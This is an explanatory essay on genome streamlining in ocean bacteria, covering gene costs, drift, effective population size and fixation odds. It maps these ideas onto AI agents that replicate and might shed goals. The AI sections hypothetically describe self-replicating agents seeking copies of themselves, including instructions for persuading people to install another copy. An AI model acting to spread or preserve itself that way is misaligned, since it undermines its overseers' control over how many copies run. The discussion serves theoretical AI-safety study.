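# Genome streamlining and what it suggests about selection for simple goals in AI agents

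## Genes as costs, and the question about AI goals

Genome streamlining is the evolution of a smaller genome through natural selection. Cells with less DNA to copy and fewer genes to express leave more descendants, and over many generations the lineage loses DNA it can do without. Biologists proposed the idea to explain why some of the most abundant bacteria in the ocean have so few genes. They still argue about it, because a genome can also shrink by accident, and because many successful organisms carry large amounts of DNA with no obvious use.

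A related question is whether AI agents would lose goals that don't help them spread, if they copy themselves or people copy them, and some versions spread more than others. The comparison with biology starts with the burden a gene places on an organism.

### What a gene is and what it costs

A genome is the complete set of DNA that an organism inherits and passes on. DNA is a double chain of paired chemical units of four kinds, so biologists measure genomes in base pairs. A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell can use, usually as the recipe for a protein. The cell transcribes the gene into RNA, a short-lived working copy, then translates the RNA into protein. Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, such as taking in nutrients, breaking down sugar and copying DNA. The products of regulatory genes switch other genes on or off as conditions change. Humans have about 19,000 protein-coding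 genes and bacteria usually have thousands, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *Why Some Bacteria Evolve Reduced Genomes* (2025).

Every step uses energy and material. Schavemaker and Lynch (2025) state the general point in *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits*: "Nothing is for free." A textbook chapter, *The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022), divides a gene's cost into three parts: copying the DNA, making the RNA and making the protein. The cell has to copy the DNA even for a gene it never uses. The chapter also counts an opportunity cost, because sugar used to build a protein can't be burned for energy.

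The three parts are far from equal. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* estimated the energy that a very simple laboratory-made cell uses for each process in one cycle of growth and division. Making proteins took about a hundred times as much as copying the DNA. Cells also use energy to make proteins they don't need at the moment. *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression* found that in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, growing on glucose and a few salts, genes with no detectable benefit accounted for 31% of all protein production, or about 22% after a correction for genes that can stand in for one another. Some of those genes may well be useful in other surroundings.

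The storage cost of a gene is what it takes to hold and copy it, while the behavioural cost is what the organism forgoes by acting on it. For example, many microbes swim with a whip-like tail called a flagellum. A cell with flagellum genes incurs their storage cost at every division, whether or not it swims. Building the tail adds a much larger cost. Schavemaker and Lynch report that construction took between 0.1% and 40% of the cell's energy budget in most of 200 single-celled species.

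### Selection, drift and effective population size

Mutations occasionally delete or break a gene. Whether the loss spreads depends partly on how the gene affected reproduction. If a gene is useless where an organism lives and reduces its number of descendants by one in ten thousand per generation, a mutant without the gene has a small advantage. Biologists express this as a selection coefficient, *s*, which is the fractional advantage or disadvantage in reproduction that a heritable change gives per generation. Here *s* is 0.0001. Selection is the cumulative effect of such differences, as the better reproducers make up a growing share of the population.

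Chance also affects which variants spread. The mutant may starve or meet a virus before it divides, and a worse competitor may happen to leave many offspring. Genetic drift is the change in variant frequencies due to chance alone. Its effects mostly average out in a large population, but in a small one they can spread a harmful variant to every member or eliminate a useful one.

Whether a population is large enough for selection to remove a useless gene depends on its effective population size, *Ne*. Schavemaker and Lynch give the rough rule that selection cannot act on fitness differences smaller than 1/*Ne*. With an *Ne* of ten million, the threshold is one in ten million, so selection can easily remove the useless gene in the example. With an *Ne* of one thousand, the threshold is one in a thousand, ten times the gene's cost, so whether the gene persists depends on drift. The same rule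 applies to genes that help. *The Costs of Cellular Features* describes each gene as facing a "use it or lose it" challenge. If a gene's benefit minus its cost is too small to outweigh drift, mutations can break the gene and selection won't stop the broken version from spreading.

*Ne* is the size of an idealised population with as much neutral genetic diversity (differences that do not affect reproduction) as the real one. The idealised population has a constant size, and everyone in it has the same chance of leaving offspring. Real populations don't meet these conditions, and they usually drift more than an idealised population of the same size. *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size* gives the example of 1,000 individuals that drift as an idealised population of 100 would.

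A head count doesn't capture this because it records how many individuals are alive now, while diversity depends on how many left descendants in the past. Population crashes have an especially large effect because the long-run figure is close to the harmonic mean of the sizes in each generation, which small values dominate. A population that repeatedly spends nine generations at a million and one at ten drifts about as much as a steady population of 100.

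Bacteria reproduce mainly by dividing, so a single beneficial mutation can spread its whole genome through the population and eliminate the diversity among rival variants (Bobay and Ochman, 2017, *The Evolution of Bacterial Genome Architecture*).

Effective population size (*Ne*) can be far smaller than the number of living individuals. There are eight billion people, yet estimates of human *Ne* range from a few hundred to a few hundred thousand, according to *Is there still evolution in the human population?*. *Evolution of Mutation Rate in Astronomically Large Phytoplankton Populations* (Krasovec, Rickaby and Filatov, 2020) estimates *Ne* at about 2.7 million for *Emiliania huxleyi*, an alga that lives in vast numbers throughout the oceans.

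Researchers estimate such figures indirectly. *Decoding populations in the ocean microbiome* explains that neutral diversity reflects the product of *Ne* and the mutation rate, so researchers measure the diversity and the mutation rate and calculate *Ne* from them. Bobay and Ochman warn that the sites researchers treat as neutral in bacteria may be under weak selection, in which case the method can underestimate *Ne* for the largest populations.

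### Two ways to a small genome

Genome reduction is the evolution of a smaller genome, whatever the cause. Genome streamlining is genome reduction caused by selection.

*Pelagibacter ubique* is a free-floating ocean bacterium in the very abundant group SAR11. Its genome has 1.3 million base pairs and 1,354 genes, with almost no spare DNA and no pseudogenes (the broken remains of former genes), according to *Design and development of synthetic microbial platform cells for bioenergy*. Giovannoni, Thrash and Temperton (2014), in *Implications of streamlining theory for microbial ecology*, attribute genomes like this to selection. Nutrients are scarce in the open ocean, so a cell that needs slightly less nitrogen to reproduce gains a small advantage, and populations are so large that selection can act on it.

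*Buchnera aphidicola* has even fewer genes. It lives inside aphids, supplies them with amino acids their diet lacks, and passes from mother to offspring. *Comparative genomics of the primary endosymbiont Buchnera aphidicola in aphid hosts* reports 684 different genes across 72 *Buchnera* genomes, of which only 256 occurred in every genome.

The usual explanation for gene loss in these bacteria is weak selection combined with deletion bias, and it has little to do with selection for a smaller genome. *Obligate Insect Endosymbionts Exhibit Increased Ortholog Length Variation* describes how each new generation of insects picks up its bacteria through a bottleneck, which keeps the effective population size (*Ne*) low, and how stable conditions inside the host make many genes unnecessary. Those genes accumulate damage that selection is too weak to remove. They are then lost through deletion bias,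 the tendency of mutation to remove more DNA than it adds. Because the bacteria are isolated, they have few chances to regain a lost gene from their neighbours.

So one cannot tell why a genome is short from its length alone. Drift can also make genomes longer. Bobay and Ochman point out that in animals and plants, where mutation tends to add DNA, weak selection lets genomes grow, and less than 5% of human DNA encodes functional proteins.

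The ocean side of the contrast is also open to doubt. *Prochlorococcus*, an abundant photosynthetic bacterium with a small genome, was long a standard example of streamlining. But Zhang, Hellweger and Luo (2024), in *Genome reduction occurred in early Prochlorococcus*, attribute its main gene losses to genetic drift during an ancient population crash.

### The question about AI goals

*Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a machine could be more intelligent than any human and still have making paperclips as its only final goal.

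That claim is about which minds are possible, and it leaves open which ones a competitive process would produce. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) gives the example of a species that works towards its own extinction. Such a species could exist, but nobody should expect natural selection to produce one.

An online essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, builds a longer argument on the same gap. It accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is logically possible but argues that training, self-modification and competition would not plausibly produce one. According to the essay, keeping such a goal takes effort, because the agent has to preserve its concept of a paperclip as its model of the world changes, reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, and fend off rivals that don't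 have the same burden.

The selection argument is that if goal content is a burden, and agents without it leave more copies, competition might remove it. However, the essay predicts that the winners will ultimately pursue greater intelligence rather than mere copying.

To apply the biology, one needs a population. A replicating agent, in what follows, is an AI agent that copies itself or that others copy, with inherited differences that affect how often this happens. The proposed correspondence then runs like this:

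| In a bacterium | In a replicating agent |
|---|---|
| Genome | Inherited weights (the numbers that fix how a neural network behaves), prompts (standing instructions) and memory (saved notes) |
| Nonessential gene | Goal content that does not help copying |
| Storage cost: DNA to hold and copy | Data to hold, copy and load |
| Behavioural cost: energy and material for the gene's products and what they do | Computing time, money and chances to copy that the agent gives up by pursuing the goal |

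At least two papers already use parts of this mapping. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the heritable characteristics of organisms to inherited model or agent configurations, and offspring to modified models or agents. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), each simulated model has a set of beliefs. Fitter models are more likely to become parents, and a child inherits its parent's beliefs, sometimes with one swapped for another. Because a swap leaves the number of beliefs unchanged, this kind of mutation cannot shrink a lineage's set of beliefs.

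Goals in an agent's weights will not evolve if every copy is perfect. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) points out that copying a model's weight file produces an exact copy, so selection has no variation to work on. Variation has to come from another source, such as retraining, editing or errors in rewriting a text. Hintze built small language models that reproduce through a text. A program in the text trains a new model on that same text, and the new model writes the text out again with occasional mistakes. When a mistake occurred in a harmless comment, all 20 of the mutant's children inherited it.

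One of Hintze's lineages also carried an abridged short story, which the models copied but never used. Over 300 steps the story's wording decayed, and two deletions cut it from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes, so every later copy took fewer resources. This could be streamlining, because selection in that lineage favoured low resource use as well as accuracy, but chance alone could also have produced two deletions in a single lineage. It would be similarly unclear why an agent's old goals had dropped out of its saved notes after repeated summarising, since this might happen because the goals took a lot of resources to keep or because the summaries lost information.

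### Short goals and lean goals

A lean objective is a goal with no content beyond what helps its bearer survive and be copied. A short goal is not necessarily lean. Deleting "Make as many paperclips as possible" would save an agent only a few bytes, but acting on it uses wire, electricity and computing time that are then unavailable for making copies of the agent. If the paperclips bring the agent nothing in return, the goal is not lean, and any pressure against it comes almost entirely from the resources used in pursuing it.

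A lean objective can be many pages long. Detailed instructions for finding cheap computers, repairing damaged files and persuading people to install another copy would be much longer than the paperclip sentence, but every line could still help the agent get copied.

Whether a goal is lean depends on its surroundings as well as its wording. *E. coli* has a set of genes for digesting lactose, the sugar in milk. Schavemaker and Lynch recount that when experimenters forced cells to use those genes with no lactose present, growth slowed by more than a simple proportional model would predict. When lactose is present, the same genes let the cells feed on it. Surroundings could also determine whether a paperclip goal helps an agent. If customers paid for paperclips and ordered more copies of whichever agent made the most, wanting paperclips would help an agent get copied, at least for as long as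 the orders came in.

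## Theory: what a gene costs and when selection can remove it

Whether selection can remove a useless gene depends on the share of the cell's resources the gene uses and the strength of genetic drift in the population. Theorists have roughly estimated both.

### The price of a gene

In *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, Lynch and Marinov (2015) measured a gene's energy requirement in ATP, the molecule that cells break down to power most of what they do. They added up the ATP that goes into a gene and its products, then divided by the ATP needed to build a new cell.

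*The Costs of Cellular Features* builds on that work and gives figures for a bacterium about the size of *E. coli*. Building the cell takes roughly 30 billion ATP. One base pair of DNA takes about 100 ATP, nearly all of it to make the two chemical units, so copying a gene of 1,000 base pairs takes about 100,000. Transcription usually takes a few times more, because the cell keeps breaking down its RNA copies and replacing them. An average *E. coli* gene has about 2,250 protein molecules in the cell at once, each a chain of some 300 amino acids, and making them takes roughly 30 million ATP, or 300 times as much as copying the DNA.

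That average is too high for a typical gene. *E. coli* has more than 4,000 genes, and at 30 million ATP each they would use about four times the cell's entire energy budget. Genes also vary in how much protein they make, from around 10 molecules per cell to 10,000. Useless genes tend to use relatively little energy. *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression* found that proteins with no measurable benefit had a median share of 13 millionths of the cell's protein production.

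To turn a cost into a selection coefficient, suppose that a cell takes in energy at a fixed rate. If a gene adds 0.1% to the energy the cell needs, the cell takes 0.1% longer to divide. The disadvantage per generation is then

*s* ≈ 0.69 × *c* / *C*

where *c* is the cost of the gene and *C* is the cell's total budget. The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, which comes in because the population grows by doubling. This leaves out any benefit from the gene. For almost all *E. coli* genes, the chapter puts the cost between one in a million and one in a thousand.

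Lynch and Marinov concluded that selection can usually act on burdens of this size in bacteria, but often can't in eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus). Eukaryotes tend to have smaller effective populations, and their cells are bigger, so the same piece of DNA takes a smaller share of the cell's energy. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* estimates that the burden of one extra base pair is about a hundred times smaller for a yeast cell than for *E. coli*.

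Some researchers reject these estimates. *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* argues that Lynch and Marinov's estimate of 23.5 ATP per amino acid is at least 84 times what *E. coli* uses to make one from glucose. Much of the difference arises because Lynch and Marinov include opportunity cost.

The dispute matters less for selection than it might seem, because lower estimates of the ATP each process uses also lower the estimate of the cell's total use. *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, a reply to Lynch that makes the same objection, estimates that linking amino acids into protein takes 3.2 billion ATP per cell, or 55% of all the ATP *E. coli* uses. That implies a total of about 5.8 billion. On those figures, the average gene's protein would take about 0.05% of the total, compared with 0.1% on Lynch's. This twofold difference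 rarely changes whether selection can remove a gene, because the energy genes require varies by a factor of a thousand.

### The odds that a mutation takes over

Suppose one cell loses a useless gene. Its descendants may come to make up the entire population, which biologists call fixation, but they are more likely to die out.

*From Bad to Good* credits the geneticist Motoo Kimura with the formula for the chance of fixation. In an idealised population of haploid organisms (those with one copy of each gene, like bacteria), it is

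*P* = (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*))

Here *P* is the probability that a new mutation, starting in one individual, reaches fixation. *N* is the number of individuals, which equals *Ne* in an idealised population, and e is the constant, about 2.718. The selection coefficient *s* is positive for a helpful mutation and negative for a harmful one.

If *s* is almost zero, *P* is about 1/*N*, because each of the *N* individuals is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole future population. If the mutation is helpful and *Ns* is large, the denominator is close to 1 and *P* is about 2*s*. So a mutation with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of spreading to the whole population. When *N* is larger than *Ne*, *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022) gives the chance as about 2*s* × *Ne*/*N*.

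Comparing *P* with the chance for a neutral mutation shows how much difference selection makes. For small *s*, the ratio depends only on *Ne* times *s*:

| Size of *Ne* × *s* | Helpful mutation: chance relative to neutral | Harmful mutation: chance relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.00000004 |

When the product is well below 1, helpful and harmful mutations are nearly equally likely to spread, and chance determines which ones do. When it is 10, a harmful mutation almost never spreads. The change is gradual and happens around 1, which is where the rough rule about 1/*Ne* comes from.

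Some laboratory experiments make selection extremely weak by restarting a population from one or two individuals every generation. According to *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process*, selection in these populations can't promote or remove mutations that change fitness by less than about 25%. The populations slowly get worse at growing, because most mutations that affect fitness are harmful.

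### Deleting a thousand base pairs, or one

A small ocean bacterium could plausibly have a genome of 1.67 million base pairs and an *Ne* of 17 million. If its energy budget is 30 billion ATP, the same as for the *E. coli*-sized cell above, copying the whole genome takes about 0.6% of that budget.

Deleting 1,000 base pairs of unused DNA saves 100,000 ATP, which is 3.3 millionths of the cell's energy budget. Multiplying that fraction by 0.69 gives an *s* of 2.3 millionths, and multiplying *s* by 17 million gives 39. For a single base pair, the saving is a thousand times smaller, so the final product is 0.04.

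| Deletion | *s* | *Ne* × *s* | Chance of fixation relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 base pair, not expressed | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 base pairs, not expressed | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 39 | 79 |
| Useless 1,000-base-pair gene, weak expression | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | about 120 | about 230 |
| Useless 1,000-base-pair gene, strong expression | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | about 12,000 | about 24,000 |

So selection can favour the loss of 1,000 base pairs but has almost no effect on the loss of one. The product reaches 1 at about 25 base pairs. Assuming protein takes half the cell's energy budget, the weakly expressed gene in the table accounts for 13 millionths of the cell's protein. The strongly expressed gene uses 30 million ATP.

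These numbers depend on cell size. In Schavemaker and Lynch's formula, a cell's energy budget grows almost in proportion to its volume, so in a cell a quarter of the size, the same genome would take a little over 2% of the budget. The product would then be about 160 for the 1,000 base pairs and 0.16 for the single base pair, which wouldn't change the conclusion.

Deleting one base pair saves almost nothing in storage, but if the deletion switches off a strongly expressed useless gene, the cell saves nearly all of the gene's 30 million ATP. Selection for silencing that gene could be about 300 times stronger than selection for removing its DNA afterwards. Selection can therefore silence a gene because of its behavioural cost long before the storage cost has much effect.

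Even deletions that selection favours usually fail to become fixed. Deleting the unexpressed 1,000 base pairs has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of fixation, compared with 1 in 17 million for a neutral deletion. Fixation is also slow. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* gives the average time as about (2/*s*) × ln(*N*) generations. At one division a day, deleting the unexpressed DNA would take 14 million generations, or roughly 40,000 years, and deleting the strongly expressed gene would take about 130 years.

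This analysis treats each mutation in isolation, but in a large bacterial population many mutations spread at the same time. A deletion with an advantage of two in a million will probably disappear if a competing lineage gains a mutation with an advantage of 1%. Theoretical work cited in the same chapter suggests that, once such interference sets in, the rate of adaptation may increase only with the logarithm of population size. Kimura's formula therefore probably overestimates a small deletion's chance of fixation if *Ne* is set to the number of cells in the population. An *Ne* estimated from genetic diversity already reflects some of the interference.

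### When phosphorus is scarcer than energy

Energy isn't always what limits growth. DNA is rich in phosphorus and nitrogen, and large parts of the ocean are short of both. Caceres, Krasovec and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of cellular nutrient economy on the evolution of genome size*, calculated what insertions and deletions cost phytoplankton, the drifting microbes that live by photosynthesis, in terms of these nutrients. Their formula looks much like the one for energy:

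*s* = −(Δ*Q*min / *Q*) × ln 2

*Q* is the amount of the scarce nutrient in the cell, *Q*min is the amount at which growth stops, and Δ*Q*min is how much the mutation changes that minimum. A deletion lowers the minimum, so Δ*Q*min is negative and *s* is positive. The formula comes from a standard model in which growth slows as *Q* falls towards *Q*min. Each base pair contains two phosphorus atoms and, on average, 7.5 nitrogen atoms, and any RNA copies add more.

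A cell of the tiny green alga *Bathycoccus prasinos* needs at least 54 million phosphorus atoms. Caceres and colleagues assume that a typical nutrient-limited cell holds 1.5 times its minimum, or about 81 million atoms in this species. Deleting 100 base pairs frees 200 phosphorus atoms, which gives an *s* of about 1.7 millionths. With an *Ne* of 10 million, their typical value for phytoplankton, *Ne* times *s* is 17. The same deletion in the giant diatom *Coscinodiscus wailesii* has an *s* nearly 400,000 times smaller, which is far too small for selection to act on.

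They applied the formula to 114 species and to changes of 1 to 1,000 base pairs. For a deletion of 100 base pairs, *s* ranged from about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶. This was large enough for selection to act on in 31 of 97 species when phosphorus was scarce, but in only 9 of 68 when nitrogen was scarce and the calculation left out DNA-packaging proteins. In *Prochlorococcus*, selection could act on a change of a single base pair under phosphorus limitation. Among eukaryotes with an available estimate of *Ne*, the smallest change selection could act on ranged from 6 to 628 base pairs. In the species with the largest nutrient requirements, the smallest change was close to a million base pairs.

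This changes the worked example, where selection for saving energy couldn't remove a single base pair but selection for saving phosphorus might. Caceres and colleagues found that in eukaryotic cells of up to 100 cubic micrometres, the DNA of an average-sized gene takes up about ten times as large a share of the phosphorus budget as of the energy budget. For nitrogen, the share was nearly five times as large.

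The calculation assumes that the DNA has no function and that the cell is short of the nutrient. To test it, the team looked at 8,260 small insertions and deletions between genes in DNA from seawater samples, most of them from two species of tiny green algae. Insertions of at least 10 base pairs were rarer within populations in phosphate-poor water than in phosphate-rich water, as the theory predicts. The difference for nitrogen was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant. The theory also predicts that long deletions should be more common in nutrient-poor water, but they weren't. The team suggests that these genomes are already so compact that a long deletion tends to damage something useful. That is reasonable, but it means the field data are better evidence that selection stops these genomes from growing than that it is still shrinking them.

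In the model, a large insertion raises the cell's total nutrient requirement, so the next insertion accounts for a smaller fraction of that total and selection against it is weaker. Once a genome has started to grow, further growth may therefore be easier.

### Shrinking without selection for smallness

Deletion bias, part of the usual explanation for *Buchnera*'s small genome, can shrink a genome even when a smaller one brings no advantage.

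Mutation alone determines how a stretch of DNA changes if it makes no difference to reproduction. If each copy mutates at a rate *u* per generation, a population of *N* cells produces *N* × *u* new mutations per generation, and each has a 1/*N* chance of fixation. The two *N*s cancel, so changes accumulate at the rate *u* however large the population is. For example, if insertions and deletions are equally common, but an insertion adds 10 base pairs on average and a deletion removes 50, every ten insertions and ten deletions leave the genome 400 base pairs shorter.

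Bacteria have a bias toward deletion. Genes that no longer work are gradually lost through repeated small deletions, and strains in laboratory culture sometimes lose as much as 5% of their genome.

Useful genes can also be lost when *Ne* is small. Suppose a gene has a net benefit of one part in a million. With an *Ne* of 100 million, *Ne* times the net benefit is 100, and a broken copy has no realistic chance of spreading through the population. With an *Ne* of 100,000, the product is 0.1, and a broken copy is about 90% as likely to spread as a neutral mutation. Once deletions remove the broken gene, the bacterium has a smaller genome and is slightly worse off than it was with the working gene.

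Drift with deletion bias therefore predicts that bacterial genomes should shrink most where *Ne* is small, while streamlining predicts the strongest selection for shrinkage where *Ne* is large. But the two can operate together. In a large population, deletion bias produces many deletions and selection favours the harmless ones, so evidence of deletion bias doesn't rule out streamlining.

By the same reasoning, a genome should grow if mutation adds more DNA than it removes. *Structural Mutations Set an Equilibrium Noncoding Genome Fraction* raises a different possibility, that mutations which rearrange, add or remove stretches of DNA bring the noncoding share of a genome to an equilibrium.

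### Extra DNA as a target for mutations

Spare DNA also gives harmful mutations more places to occur, a disadvantage that doesn't depend on energy or nutrients. Biologists call this idea the mutational hazard hypothesis. For example, many eukaryotic genes contain introns, stretches that the cell must cut out of the RNA before making the protein. The cell recognises an intron by about 20 to 30 bases near its ends. A mutation in one of those bases can ruin the gene, so a gene with an intron breaks more often than the same gene without one.

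The hazard is roughly the mutation rate per base multiplied by the number of extra bases where a mutation could do harm. *The Costs of Cellular Features* calculates this for 10 extra bases that a gene depends on. With a bacterial mutation rate of about one in 10 billion per base per generation, the disadvantage is 10⁻⁹. In vertebrates, which mutate about a hundred times faster, it is 10⁻⁷. The disadvantage from the energy used by the same 10 base pairs falls from about 10⁻⁸ in a typical bacterium to 10⁻¹⁰ in a multicellular eukaryote. So energy is usually the bigger reason for a bacterium to lose spare DNA, and mutation is the bigger reason for an animal or plant, although even then the hazard is often too small for selection to overcome drift.

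The theory depends on extra DNA being harmful, but accumulating when the harm is too slight for selection to prevent it. For this reason, Lynch (2011), in *Statistical Inference on the Mechanisms of Genome Evolution*, rejects the label "neutral theory", which people sometimes use as if extra DNA made no difference. According to *Nucleotide diversity of the Chlamydomonas reinhardtii plastid genome*, the theory predicts compact genomes where the product of effective population size and mutation rate is high.

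Evidence for that prediction is mixed. *Rapid Evolution of Enormous, Multichromosomal Genomes in Flowering Plant Mitochondria* reports huge genomes in mitochondria (the energy-producing compartments of eukaryotic cells) that also have exceptionally high mutation rates. This seems to conflict with the hypothesis, since a higher mutation rate should make each spare base more dangerous. In animals, where the hypothesis was supposed to explain a great deal, *Effective population size does not explain long-term variation in genome size* reports that the expected link with *Ne* is missing.

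## What ocean bacteria have lost

In theory, selection removes useless DNA most effectively from tiny cells that live in enormous populations and are short of nutrients. *Pelagibacter ubique* fits this description well, and belongs to SAR11, a group that makes up about a quarter of all microbial cells in the ocean. It became the standard example of streamlining after Giovannoni, Tripp and colleagues described its genome in *Genome Streamlining in a Cosmopolitan Oceanic Bacterium* (2005).

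### The genome of *Pelagibacter ubique*

In a comparison of 244 microbial genomes, only organisms that live in or on a host had fewer genes than *P. ubique*, which has 1,354.

The genome is so short partly because it contains little except genes. The median gap between neighbouring genes is three base pairs, the shortest then known for any cell. Genes fill more than 95% of the genome, compared with 85% to 90% in a typical bacterium, according to *Gene Expansion and Positive Selection as Bacterial Adaptations to Oligotrophic Conditions* (2019). *P. ubique* has no pseudogenes, no viral genes and no transposons (stretches of DNA that can insert copies of themselves elsewhere in a genome), and it has very few duplicate genes.

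*P. ubique* kept most of its genes for making basic materials, whereas parasites with small genomes have usually lost many of theirs and take the materials from the host. In the 2005 analysis, *P. ubique* had complete pathways for making all 20 amino acids and lacked pathways for only five vitamins. Later experiments revealed other needs. Giovannoni and colleagues report in their 2014 review of streamlining theory that the cells need either the amino acid glycine or something they can turn into it, and that they can't use sulphate, the most common form of sulphur in seawater. In the Sargasso Sea, 67% of SAR11 protein was for transport, which the cells use to gather food.

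The 2005 paper attributes all this to streamlining, which should work best in large populations that don't go through drastic crashes.

Nitrogen is one resource the cells may be saving. A G-C pair in DNA contains eight nitrogen atoms and an A-T pair seven, and only 29.7% of the base pairs in *P. ubique* are G-C. Mutation alone can also lower that percentage. Some strains of *Prochlorococcus*, the photosynthetic bacterium, have few G-C pairs and have lost a repair enzyme that prevents many G-C pairs from mutating to A-T. But *P. ubique* still has the enzyme, so its low percentage must have another cause. According to the 2014 review, streamlined marine bacteria also tend to use amino acids with less nitrogen, such as lysine in place of arginine, but the equivalent evidence for phosphorus is unconvincing.

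Faster copying is an unlikely benefit of a smaller genome. Bacteria with smaller genomes don't generally divide faster, and *P. ubique* divides only about once every two days.

SAR11's small size makes the energy argument stronger than in the earlier worked example. A SAR11 cell has a volume of about 0.01 cubic micrometres, roughly a hundredth that of an *E. coli*-sized cell, so each base pair uses about a hundred times the share of the cell's energy budget. If *Ne* is again 17 million, *Ne* times *s* for deleting one base pair rises from 0.04 to about 4. Selection could then trim gaps down to a few base pairs, although biologists dispute how large *Ne* is in these bacteria.

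### *Prochlorococcus* and other marine lineages

Most *Prochlorococcus* strains have genomes of 1.6 to 1.8 million base pairs. Two strains from the branch that split off earliest have 2.4 and 2.7 million, and almost twice as many of the regulatory proteins called sigma factors. Dufresne, Garczarek and Partensky (2005), in *Accelerated evolution associated with genome reduction in a free-living prokaryote*, concluded that the smaller genomes shrank through a different process from those of bacteria that live inside other cells. *Strong Genome-Wide Selection Early in the Evolution of Prochlorococcus* (2014) argues that selection caused the reduction, while Zhang and colleagues argue that drift did.

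Similar genomes occur in several other marine groups. The 2014 review lists OM43, which feeds on methanol and has 1.3 million base pairs, SAR86, with 1.25 to 1.7 million, and a group of marine Actinobacteria with fewer than a million. *Genome-streamlined SAR202 bacteria are widely present and active in the euphotic ocean* (2025) examined 392 SAR202 genomes and classed 70 as streamlined, with 1.1 to 2 million base pairs and few G-C pairs. Other SAR202 genomes had up to 5.1 million base pairs. *Phylogenomics of SAR116 Clade Reveals Two Subclades with Different Evolutionary Trajectories* (2021) found that, of the two branches of SAR116, the one with streamlined genomes is more widespread.

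Biologists were slow to notice how common small genomes are because bacteria with them are hard to grow in the laboratory. Giovannoni and colleagues note that most laboratory strains from nutrient-poor water have genomes of more than 2.9 million base pairs, while genomes in natural plankton communities are mostly 1 to 2 million. In DNA collected directly from the environment, the average genome size was 1.6 million base pairs in the Sargasso Sea and 4.7 million in soil.

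If distantly related groups lost DNA independently in the same nutrient-poor water, selection is a natural explanation. But nutrient scarcity and small genomes don't always occur together. Bacteria that live at high temperatures also tend to have small genomes, with no sign that saving nutrients is the reason. In the nutrient-poor water studied in *Gene Expansion and Positive Selection*, the three most prevalent bacteria had genomes of average size, about 3.5 to 4 million base pairs.

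Some ocean bacteria do well with large genomes too. *Vibrio* and similar bacteria have genomes of 4 to 5.3 million base pairs, which include regulatory systems for switching between ways of living. The 2005 paper suggests that they grow quickly when a pulse of food arrives and reproduce less efficiently between pulses, while *P. ubique* lives on the low background supply. On this view, the benefits of a large genome can outweigh the burden of maintaining it where the food supply varies.

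### Regulatory genes shrink fastest

A bacterium with half as many genes as another usually has far fewer than half as many regulators. Van Nimwegen (2003), in *Scaling laws in the functional content of genomes*, counted genes of different kinds in more than 100 sequenced genomes and found that the numbers roughly follow

*n* = λ × *g*^α

Here *g* is the total number of genes, *n* is the number in one category, and λ and α are constants for that category. If α is 1, the category takes up the same share of every genome. If α is 2, a genome with half as many genes has a quarter as many in the category.

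| Type of gene in bacteria | Exponent α | Share left when total genes halve |
|---|---|---|
| Two-component systems (sensors that control genes) | 2.07 | 24% |
| Regulation of transcription | 1.87 | 27% |
| Metabolism | 1.01 | 50% |
| Cell cycle | 0.47 | 72% |
| DNA replication | 0.43 | 74% |
| Making proteins | 0.13 | 91% |

*P. ubique* has about a third as many genes as *E. coli*, so it would be expected to have only about an eighth as many transcription regulators.

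Van Nimwegen explains the pattern with a simple model in which genomes change mainly by duplicating and deleting genes. If regulators increase by 2% whenever the total number of genes increases by 1%, and this ratio is the same in every lineage, the number of regulators grows as the square of the total. In a 2004 follow-up, van Nimwegen proposed that the ratio can also apply when a genome is shrinking, so that deleting a regulator is twice as likely to improve fitness as deleting an average gene. It is less clear why the ratio should be two, but van Nimwegen speculated that each new regulator works like a switch and doubles the number of states the cell can be in.

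The pattern comes from comparing living species, so it doesn't show what any one lineage lost or whether selection was responsible. SAR11 has fewer sigma factors than expected for its genome size, which suggests that its way of life also affects the number.

A sigma factor attaches to the enzyme that transcribes genes and directs it to a particular set of them. Many bacteria have one for everyday growth and others for emergencies. *P. ubique* has only two, one for general use and one for heat shock. It lacks the usual ones for nitrogen starvation and for surviving after growth stops. It has four two-component systems, which appear to respond to phosphate shortage, nitrogen shortage, salt balance and the cell's chemical oxidation state. The 2005 analysis also found no genes for sensing how crowded the surroundings are, and none for two enzymes that many cells use to control how fast they break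 down sugar. When researchers added nutrients, the cells didn't grow faster.

Some of the regulation that remains is very compact. A riboswitch is a piece of RNA that changes shape when it binds a small molecule, which turns protein production up or down without a separate regulatory protein. *P. ubique* has one that responds to glycine. One *Prochlorococcus* strain has only six known protein regulators but 24 RNAs that don't code for protein, some of which become more active under stress. Cells can also control finished proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them, and *Phosphoproteomics reveals essential regulatory roles of phosphorylation in marine oligotrophic bacteria* (2025) finds that marine bacteria from nutrient-poor water do this. So a count of regulatory genes somewhat understates how much control the cells have.

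Losing a regulator can lead to the loss of other genes. The leprosy bacterium has 1,116 pseudogenes, while its close relative, the tuberculosis bacterium, has six. The 2014 review cites evidence that the leprosy bacterium first lost some sigma factors through drift. The genes those factors had controlled were then no longer useful, and mutations broke them.

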